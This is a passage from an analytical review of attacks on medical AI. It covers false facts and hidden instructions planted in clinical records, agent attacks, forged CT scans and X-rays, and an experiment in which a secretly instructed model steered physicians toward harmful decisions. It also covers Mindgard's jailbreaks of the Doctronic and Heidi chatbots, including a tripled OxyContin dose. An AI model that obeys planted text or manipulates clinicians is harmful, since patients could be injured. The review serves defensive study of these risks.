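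The imagined attacker had planted malicious code in the patient's browser, for instance through an extension, to alter messages before they reached the model. Such code could often also change the reply on the patient's screen without fooling the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to hidden text than of how dangerous browser extensions are.

### False facts

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, put one invented medical detail into otherwise ordinary clinical cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A warning in the prompt greatly reduced the rate.

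A later study by some of the same researchers more closely resembled the planted allergy. They added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* In one example, the summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Mount Sinai reports that the study used nine models and more than a million prompts, while *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

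Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) report the largest detailed results in *MedMisBench*. They took 10,932 medical questions and wrote a false claim to support each wrong answer, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question came with one of these claims. The models now missed 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. In most of these cases they chose the answer that the claim supported, so the extra text had not simply confused them.

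The apparent source of the claim made a large difference. Claims written like a guideline or official note succeeded 69.5% of the time, plain statements with no source 65.2%, and claims presented as the patient's own belief only 18.5%. An attacker would therefore be more likely to succeed by forging a hospital document than by lying to the chatbot about a diagnosis.

In a second version of the test, the models saw a true statement for the correct answer alongside false claims for all the others. The attack's success rate fell to 18.7%, and average accuracy was almost the same as without any claims. Contradictory evidence seems to help, as the note about amoxicillin might in the allergy example, but an attacker who can edit the whole document can remove that evidence.

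These results may partly reflect the exam format. Exam questions normally contain only true information, and a candidate who disputed it would do badly. A model trained on many such questions may have learned to accept whatever they contain, and it might be more sceptical of a letter in a long medical record. Some of the items were also flawed. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed a sample and agreed in only 84% of cases that the original answer was still correct after the false claim was added.

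The models often have enough medical knowledge to reject the false text. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which an attack had succeeded and asked the same model to judge the inserted passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected the passage in 84–89% of these cases. The attacks included explicit instructions as well as persuasive notes, so the finding is not limited to false facts.

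### Teams of models and agents with access to records

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case as a team, in the hope that the copies will correct one another. Sakib and colleagues tested two such teams on 591 medical exam questions with eight kinds of attack. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model and 26.8% and 21.7% of the time against the two teams. With Llama-3.3-70B, they tested only one team, and attacks succeeded more often against it (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Every member of a team reads the same altered record, so the members tend to make the same mistake. In the Llama team, a majority agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of unaltered cases and almost two thirds of attacked ones.

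An agent with permission to update records can do more damage. In the allergy example, it might copy the false entry into the hospital's official allergy list. Other doctors and programs would then rely on that entry, and deleting the original discharge summary would no longer remove the error.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated versions of more than 50 programs, including email, file storage and payment systems. When an outsider planted the attack, agents built with Google's ADK toolkit carried out the attacker's goal in 55.7% of tasks. When the user was the attacker, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 59.6%. Attacks on Claude Code, the most resistant agent, still succeeded more than 25% of the time.

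These figures combine 14 fields, including finance and coding, so they are not estimates for a hospital agent. The researchers had also refined their attacks on a substitute agent, which makes the test harder than a casual attempt. Attacks placed in ordinary content such as emails generally worked less well than those placed in an agent's tool descriptions or in its "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. A hospital might therefore face more risk from the supplier of an add-on than from the writer of a referral letter.

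Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful change had occurred in the simulated program. Some agents carried out the action and then refused it in their final message, so a test based only on that message would have scored those cases as safe.

Medical tests of agents often stop before the agent's actions take effect. MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 300 tasks written by physicians, lets agents look up patients and submit orders. But *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) explains that its server acknowledges orders without saving them, so researchers can judge only what the agent tried to do. A false allergy could not spread from one task to the next there. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* isolates a still smaller step, in which a model must choose the more trustworthy of a genuine guideline and an altered copy. That is probably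 easier than spotting an altered guideline by itself, as an agent would have to if its search returned only the false version.

### Whether newer models resist better

Success rates from different studies are not comparable because the attacks vary so much in strength. Two groups each ran the same attack on an older and a newer model from one company, with opposite results. In the test by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted invented details more often than GPT-4o. In the test with surgical videos, false text in the prompt reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 48 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 35, so the newer model was more resistant but still unreliable.

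The 2026 results also vary widely between companies' models. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a single false claim misled GPT-5.4 36% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%, all at the higher of two reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy on the original questions, so a hospital that chose its model by exam score would have picked one of the easiest to mislead. More reasoning slightly helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it raised the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was misled from 37.5% to 54.0%.

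There is thus no clear downward trend, at least for false facts. Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these experiments, so a hospital would need to repeat the tests on the version it uses.

### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

Most of these experiments count wrong answers, but some wrong answers could do far more harm than others. Zhou and colleagues' panel reviewed 89 answers that models gave after seeing a false claim. In 34 (38%), the model had adopted the claim and given a wrong answer that could seriously harm a patient. But 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% in the benchmark as a whole, so an attack would probably lead to a dangerous answer less often than in this sample.

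In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) scored the severity of harm directly. They tested 13 models with public weights, placing the attack either in the user's question or in a retrieved document. Harm from attacks in documents was more often moderate and less often severe than harm from attacks in the question. A defence could therefore block many attacks and still miss the most dangerous ones.

Another language model rated each answer in that study from 0 to 4. The judging model's output was unusable in 27% of the judgements, and the main results count all of these as unsafe. This is a cautious rule for a safety test, but it can make attacks look more successful than they were. Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 cases are attacks, and the rest are ordinary or borderline questions.

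Few of the studies tested people on the same material. One that did used MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about safety and trustworthiness. Five medical professionals answered 200 of them and did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison, with a notable gap in resistance to manipulation, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026). However, they answered by themselves, and a doctor who has just read a chatbot's confident advice may be easier to mislead.

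No real patient received the advice in these experiments. A pharmacist would probably refuse to dispense thalidomide to a pregnant woman, so that attack might not harm a patient even if it worked on the model every time. A false penicillin allergy is much more likely to go unnoticed, because avoiding penicillin looks like the careful choice.

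## Experiments on whether clinicians notice

People who worry about wrong outputs are usually told that a clinician will review them. This "human oversight" can mean three different tasks: spotting a forged image, spotting a wrong output about a genuine image, or resisting AI-generated arguments for the wrong decision. Most experiments test only one of these, and people who do well at one may do badly at another.

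### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues tested whether radiologists would notice forged lung scans. These forgeries change what the radiologist sees, unlike invisible perturbations.

The software cuts a small cube out of the 3D scan, blanks the middle and uses a neural network to fill the gap. The researchers trained one network on cubes containing large nodules, which are lumps that may be cancer, so it always fills the gap with a nodule. They trained another on cubes with only tiny harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish the filled cubes from genuine ones, which makes the forgeries more realistic. The software then pastes the cube back and adds noise to hide the blurring. The alteration takes milliseconds, so malware could make it before the radiologist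 opens the scan.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing what the experiment was about. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans. They agreed that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist mentioned some noise near one removed tumour, and nobody reported anything else odd.

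The radiologists described the images correctly, so most of these answers should not be called reading errors. Greater diagnostic skill would not have helped, and the more experienced radiologists rated the added tumours as more malignant.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries in 20 more scans. The paper gives two sets of results for this trial, with the attack still succeeding for 60% of added tumours and 87% of removed ones in one set, and for 70% and 90% in the other. There were only five scans of each kind, so a few readings could account for the difference. In both sets, the warning helped much more with added tumours than with removed ones, probably because an added tumour gives a suspicious radiologist something to examine. The radiologists also labelled many genuine findings as fake.

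Mirsky and colleagues suggest that people miss signs of tampering because they are concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in CT scans. About 83% did not notice a picture of a gorilla in the last scan, though it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

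The forgeries also fooled a lung cancer screening program that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. Mirsky and colleagues write that it misdiagnosed every altered patient, although their detailed counts show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed. Using the program alongside a radiologist, or adding a second radiologist, may not catch such mistakes because, like the teams of language models, they would all be reading the same altered file.

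Human inspection did work against a cruder forgery. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes.

The experiment covered only the reading of scans, not the care that would follow. In a hospital, a biopsy, which is frightening and somewhat risky, would probably show that an added tumour did not exist. A removed tumour would reappear on the next unaltered scan, but the patient might have lost months of treatment by then. Mirsky and colleagues point out that some attackers would not need the deception to last. For example, a politician might withdraw from an election after a false diagnosis, even if later tests corrected it.

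### The interception test in a hospital

The same researchers tested whether an attacker could reach the scans in a working radiology department, with the hospital's permission. They waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors. They then connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network, and hid it under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

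The researchers scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner's workstation sent each scan over the network twice, once openly and once through a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but both copies were readable. Within ten minutes, the intercepting device also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The company that supplied the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

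This is good evidence about one hospital's network around 2018. The radiologists in the reading experiment saw altered scans from a public collection, so no single test covered every step from the hidden device to a wrong diagnosis.

### Forged mammograms and X-rays

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a similar method to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. They also trained a model to detect breast cancer, and the forgeries changed its answer for 251 of the 363 images it had first classified correctly (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the answer for 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so for 209 of 319. The model was mediocre even on unaltered images, missing 30 of the 74 genuine cancers. A model that reports cancer in an image with realistic cancerous tissue is doing roughly what its developer wanted, so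 the 69.1% is weak evidence of how it would respond to invisible perturbations.

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real. Half were fake, but the specialists did not know that. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its forged version and the difference between them, and judged 440 new mammograms. They did not make diagnoses. The table shows the percentage of fake and real images that each specialist identified correctly before and after this training.

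| Years of experience | Fakes, before | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 13 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 7 | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| Under 1 | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

The detection rates mean little without the last two columns. After training, the specialist with 13 years of experience caught 65% of the fakes but accepted only 49% of the real images as real, a combined result not much better than guessing. Only the specialist with 12 years of experience clearly benefited from the training. Zhou and colleagues think that better training could still help and that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms. They had reduced the images' resolution, which may have made the real ones look less familiar.

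More recent image generators can produce a whole X-ray from a written description. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries first rated the technical quality of X-rays, some of them made by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better. Fractures in the fake images tended to look too clean.

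That trial used an older ChatGPT model. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer generators from OpenAI and Google on four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes. The radiologists identified 56% of the X-rays that the generators had made from text alone, but only 34% of those made by adding a disease to a real, normal X-ray. The second method is more useful for fraud because a person could submit a diseased version of their own X-ray to an insurer.

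The radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake, and caught 45% of the fakes overall. Suppose a hospital had the same error rates and one X-ray in 1,000 was fake. Among 100,000 X-rays, its radiologists would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and raise about 7,600 false alarms, or roughly 170 for every fake caught, and staff would soon stop investigating. The calculation is rough, because 80% of the images in the experiment were fake, and radiologists who expect fakes to be rare would probably raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer fakes.

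When a radiologist had missed a fake made from a real X-ray, Wang and colleagues showed it again beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease and asked which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Radiologists rarely have such a comparison in ordinary work.

### Wrong advice about a genuine image

Errors caused by an invisible perturbation should in principle be the easiest for a human reviewer to catch, because the image still shows the evidence for the right answer. Pal and colleagues had a clinician read their attacked X-rays, but did not test whether a wrong output from the model would sway the reading.

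Other experiments have tested whether clinicians notice AI errors without adversarial examples, since the reader's task is the same whatever caused the error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image on the standard scale for breast findings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

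When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for the inexperienced, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not directly show how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than they would have done alone. An attacker could copy the method by waiting until users trusted a system before tampering with it.

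In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. False markings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. The effect was also milder in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, perhaps partly because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

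Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians in a chest X-ray experiment did so even after such a warning.

Doctors can read an image correctly and still let a wrong AI estimate change how they manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast images accompanied by wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to match the AI. A hospital that checked only the written category would have missed these mistakes.

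Some evidence suggests, by contrast, that readers can challenge an AI when reviewing its opinion is their main job. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied screening in which a second reader reviews a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI as when it came from a human colleague. But the AI also produced more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%).

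### A model instructed to mislead physicians

A conversational model can give reasons for a wrong answer, respond to doubts and choose which facts to mention. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on clinicians who face such a model.

The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease. They worked through anonymised cases with an AI assistant, making a sequence of decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Each physician used the same model under two secret instructions. One was to steer the physician towards correct options, and the other was to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options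 were correct and which were harmful.

The researchers counted results at 2,485 points where the model had a target decision. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Physician's decision | Helpful instruction | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful | 2% | 49% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |

After adjustment, the harmful instruction raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). It also made other wrong decisions more common, so counting only harmful decisions understates how much it degraded the physicians' judgement. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the harmful instruction, compared with 21 with the helpful instruction.

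Of the 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49 reported something unusual but had still made at least one harmful decision, so noticing an assistant's odd behaviour does not necessarily protect the patient. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. A hospital that relied on complaints to detect such an attack would therefore receive very few, and most would probably look like reports of ordinary AI mistakes.

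Each physician worked under both instructions, so the difference cannot be due to weaker doctors using the harmful version. Both versions used the same model, so it cannot be due to one assistant being generally less capable or less fluent. The participants were physicians working in their own field, whereas many experiments on AI advice use students or general readers.

Clinical experience gave Barrit's participants no clear protection. This differs from the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, and from Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which a researcher reports that experienced primary care physicians were much more resilient when the AI made mistakes. One possible reason is that an AI mistake usually stays the same, so an expert can check it against what they know and reject it, whereas a model with a harmful goal can switch to another argument when one isn't working.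 Barrit's participants also shared an area of expertise, so there may have been fewer real beginners to compare with the experts.

Barrit and colleagues did not compare either condition with physicians working alone. The helpful model steered physicians towards the answers the experts had chosen, which an ordinary assistant would not always produce, so the 83% is probably higher than physicians would achieve with a typical product, and perhaps higher than they would achieve alone. The 47-point gap measures how much physicians' decisions can change between the two extremes of a model's instructions. The harm compared with having no AI is likely to be somewhat smaller, although it would be surprising if nearly half of specialists' unaided decisions at these points were harmful.

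The setting also removed many of the usual safeguards. In an intensive care unit, a nurse may question an order, a pharmacist may refuse a dose, and a colleague may disagree on the next ward round. Later scans and blood tests might show the diagnosis was wrong. The physicians also knew their decisions could not hurt a real patient, so they may have taken less care than usual. But they did not face night shifts, interruptions and several sick patients at once, which would make checking harder. The experiment measures how often the first safeguard, the physician's own check, failed, and patients would be harmed less often than that.

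The attacker in this experiment also had a lot of control, because they could write the model's instructions. A supplier can do this, as can an employee with access to the assistant's configuration. A company with motives like Practice Fusion's could favour its sponsor's drug in the same way, probably with gentler steering than Barrit and colleagues used. Someone who hides a sentence in a referral letter has much less control. The sentence would have to take over the model and keep it working towards the attacker's goal for a whole conversation. The experiment does not show how often that would happen.

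A similar experiment suggests that the problem is not limited to doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which weight-loss medicine to buy. Advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. User satisfaction is a poor warning signal. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, and 79% said the same of one that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

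### What a reviewer can check against

Trusting a medical AI system is often reasonable. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 physicians, ordinary AI assistance reduced the harm in their answers to clinical cases. Rejecting all such advice would mean losing that benefit. But a physician who accepts most of it has little reason to become suspicious if someone changes the system's instructions.

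Human review probably works best when the reviewer has evidence that the attacker could not alter. A radiologist who looks at the original image before seeing the model's output has a fair chance of catching an evasion attack. The radiologist can do little about a forged scan unless an earlier scan, a biopsy or a blood test contradicts it. A doctor who gets both the facts and the reasoning from a chatbot may have only memory to check them against.

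According to Columbia DBMI, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were noticeably more likely to defer to it. A hospital could require doctors to record a provisional decision first, but this would take time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save time. It would also be of limited use with a conversational model, which can continue to influence the doctor after its first answer.

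Seeing patients' outcomes may not stop doctors from relying on a mistaken AI either. Khusainov's Russian-language article *Doctors Continued to Trust Mistaken AI Prompts* (2026) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors decided whether to give a new drug to a series of imaginary patients, whom an AI system had classified as likely to respond well or less well. After each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's wrong classification even though the outcomes contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to recognise that the drug did not work at all.

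Doctors may also have a legal reason to go along with the software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors believe this, some will accept advice they would otherwise question, including advice that an attacker has changed.

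## Security tests and incident records of systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained, borrowed or queried for an experiment, and much less comes from products that patients depend on. The fullest public record concerns Doctronic, a New York company. Utah has allowed the company's AI system to renew prescriptions since January 2026.

### Utah's prescription pilot

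State laws normally let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, and it did so for Doctronic. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement* (2026).

A patient visits a website built for the programme, proves their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their health and medicines. The system checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the system can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy if it finds no problem, and otherwise passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state does not let it start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled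 substances such as opioids.

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews the prescription soon after the system issues it, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) puts that sample at 5% to 10% of renewals.

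### What Mindgard found

Mindgard, a British security company that grew out of Lancaster University, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January, shortly after the pilot began. Its researchers manipulated the chatbot in conversation until it falsely claimed that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended, treated methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine, and gave the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, triple the usual dose for most adults. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career", according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

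Mindgard reports that the tripled dose also appeared in the note that the chatbot writes for a physician. This matters more than the conversation, because a doctor who reads the note later does not know that the patient tricked the chatbot into giving a false answer.

Mindgard reported the flaws to Doctronic's support team on 23 January. According to Mindgard, a member of staff replied that day, so the company did not simply ignore the report. On 25 January, Mindgard received an automated message that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws were still there and that it planned to publish, and Doctronic closed that ticket too on 29 January. The support desk probably had no process for handling security reports, since it closed this one twice while the flaws remained.

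Mindgard went public about 40 days after its first message. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a company 90 days except in special circumstances. Mindgard may have thought the closed tickets justified going public early, though waiting longer would have given Doctronic more time to fix the problem.

### The company's and the state's reply

Doctronic and the state both replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the renewal system was "structurally different" from the public chatbot, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. The renewal system identifies the drug from the patient's medical record, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks the dose against outside databases. Ordinary program code enforces the list of permitted drugs, so nothing a user types can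 add OxyContin to it. Pavelle also told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled drugs, whatever appears in a conversation or a note, and that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription.

If this description is accurate, the design is good. Language models have no firm barrier between instructions and data, so Doctronic puts one in the conventional software around the model. A manipulated chatbot could then promise a triple dose of an opioid but could not order it.

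The evidence for the design comes from the company that built it and the state office that approved it. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his firm could not "prove or disprove the existence of another instance of the chatbot". The Next Web calls the separation reassuring but not conclusive.

Fixed rules also cover only part of the decision, because they can check the drug and the dose but not whether the patient has new side effects or has become pregnant. The system has to learn that from the conversation, so someone who manipulated the conversation might get a permitted drug renewed when a doctor would have stopped it. The motive for this is weaker than for opioids, and Pavelle said he didn't know of a large black market for statins. A patient who wanted to keep an unsuitable drug could also lie to a human doctor, which takes no technical skill.

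### What the test established

Mindgard showed that a medical chatbot open to the public could be prompted to recommend a dangerous dose and would include it in a clinical note. Neither Doctronic nor the state disputes this. Pavelle and Garraghan agree that language models in general have this weakness.

Mindgard did not reach the renewal system or ask for a prescription, so the test did not show that a doctor would have acted on the note. The changes lasted for one session and did not affect other users. A demonstration like this also gives no success rate, so the system could resist most attempts or hardly any.

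The OxyContin example made the finding newsworthy, but it was an easy test of the safeguards, because the company's doctors cannot prescribe the drug through the service and would probably notice a tripled dose. A modest change to the dose of a blood pressure drug would be a harder test. The experiments on clinicians suggest that doctors do not reliably catch plausible errors, so a company can't assume that its reviewers would catch them.

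Mindgard sells AI security testing and gains from alarming results. Doctronic gains from reassuring ones, and the state had already approved the pilot. These interests are a reason to be careful with each side's interpretation, but they do not change what the chatbot wrote. An independent evaluator could settle most of the dispute by attacking a copy of the renewal system with Doctronic's permission.

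The state has so far relied mainly on its own review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, acknowledged that an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". It concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. The hard stops address Mindgard's most alarming example, but the conclusion about typical users does not address Mindgard's report, because an attacker is by definition not a typical user.

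### The pilot since the report

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had vetted the system before launch.

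In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

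The sample was small and the reviewers work for Doctronic. Even with a large sample and independent reviewers, the figures would describe only patients who were honestly trying to renew their prescriptions. The same limit applies to a result that Doctronic gave the state before the launch, in which its AI matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. An attacker would try to find or create more cases like the four that didn't match.

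Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the pilot was still in its first phase, the state had started an independent review, and officials had formed a working group with the medical board. Doctronic plans to adjust the system so that it refers fewer cases to doctors. This would help honest patients but remove some referrals that might stop dishonest patients, so the company would need to repeat its security tests after the change.

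In July Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. The FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October Utah also had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Doctronic's 12-month waiver should end around the turn of the year unless the state extends it.

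The physician's review is currently the main protection against an attack that gets past the fixed rules, but it will weaken at each phase. If doctors in phase three checked a random 10% of renewals and recognised half of the manipulated cases they saw, 95% of manipulated cases would go undetected. The other 5% would be detected only after the patient had the drug.

Mindgard has also tested Heidi, an AI note-taking assistant for doctors. *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that the manipulated assistant gave diagnostic advice, which it is not meant to do, and explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity. The article also cites Australian media reports that the country's medicines regulator is reviewing the product. The test shows that a user could remove the assistant's limits. A different attack, in which a patient alters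 the doctor's notes by saying something during the consultation, would be more worrying.

### Authorised devices examined on paper

Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on an FDA-authorised diagnostic device. Researchers have instead searched manufacturers' public documents for weak points.

In their review of 20 authorised devices, Elnawawy and colleagues also looked for known flaws in the equipment that supplies each device with data. One of the devices, IDx-DR, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developer had assessed the security of the software but not of the camera it works with. The camera came with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known flaws. An intruder could use one of these flaws to install malware that alters each photograph before IDx-DR receives it.

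For 11 of the 20 devices, the researchers found no security guideline that the manufacturer had followed. The public summaries show that many of these devices reached the market without any public evidence of security testing. The summaries are too short to support the researchers' conclusion that many manufacturers do not evaluate security at all, because a manufacturer may have done tests that it didn't mention.

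The same study tested the Bluetooth attack on glucose readings, using a stand-in model and recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Their sensors took a reading about every five minutes for eight weeks. The imagined attacker could see other values on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses, but could change only the glucose readings.

A search program replaced the real readings with values between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. The model then predicted high glucose for patients whose levels were normal or low, and in some cases the attack worked every time. Suppose a patient's true level is 65, low enough to need sugar. The app receives a reading of 200, predicts that glucose will stay high and recommends insulin, which lowers the true level further. The patient could lose consciousness or die.

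The false readings in this experiment differ from invisible changes to an X-ray because a simple formula with no machine learning would also recommend insulin for a reading of 200. The experiment is therefore good evidence that insulin software is only as safe as the link to its sensor, but weak evidence that machine learning makes the problem worse. The researchers changed recorded data instead of breaking into a real Bluetooth link, and relied on earlier work to argue that an attacker could break into one.

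Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated much of this kind of analysis. Their tool reads a device's documentation and lists the technologies it mentions, such as Wi-Fi or a particular operating system. It looks up each one in a public database of known software flaws and takes the ten most recent entries. A language model then judges which of these flaws could let someone feed false data to the device and outlines a possible attack for each.

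The researchers applied the tool to five FDA-cleared devices and checked by hand every flaw that the language model had selected.

| Device | Purpose | Flaws the tool selected | Flaws confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 |
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 |
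| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 |

Of the 36 confirmed flaws, 14 had no patch, and three of those 14 were rated severe or critical. "Confirmed" means a person read the description and judged the flaw relevant. Nobody attacked a device, and a hospital may already have blocked the route an attacker would need to exploit a given flaw.

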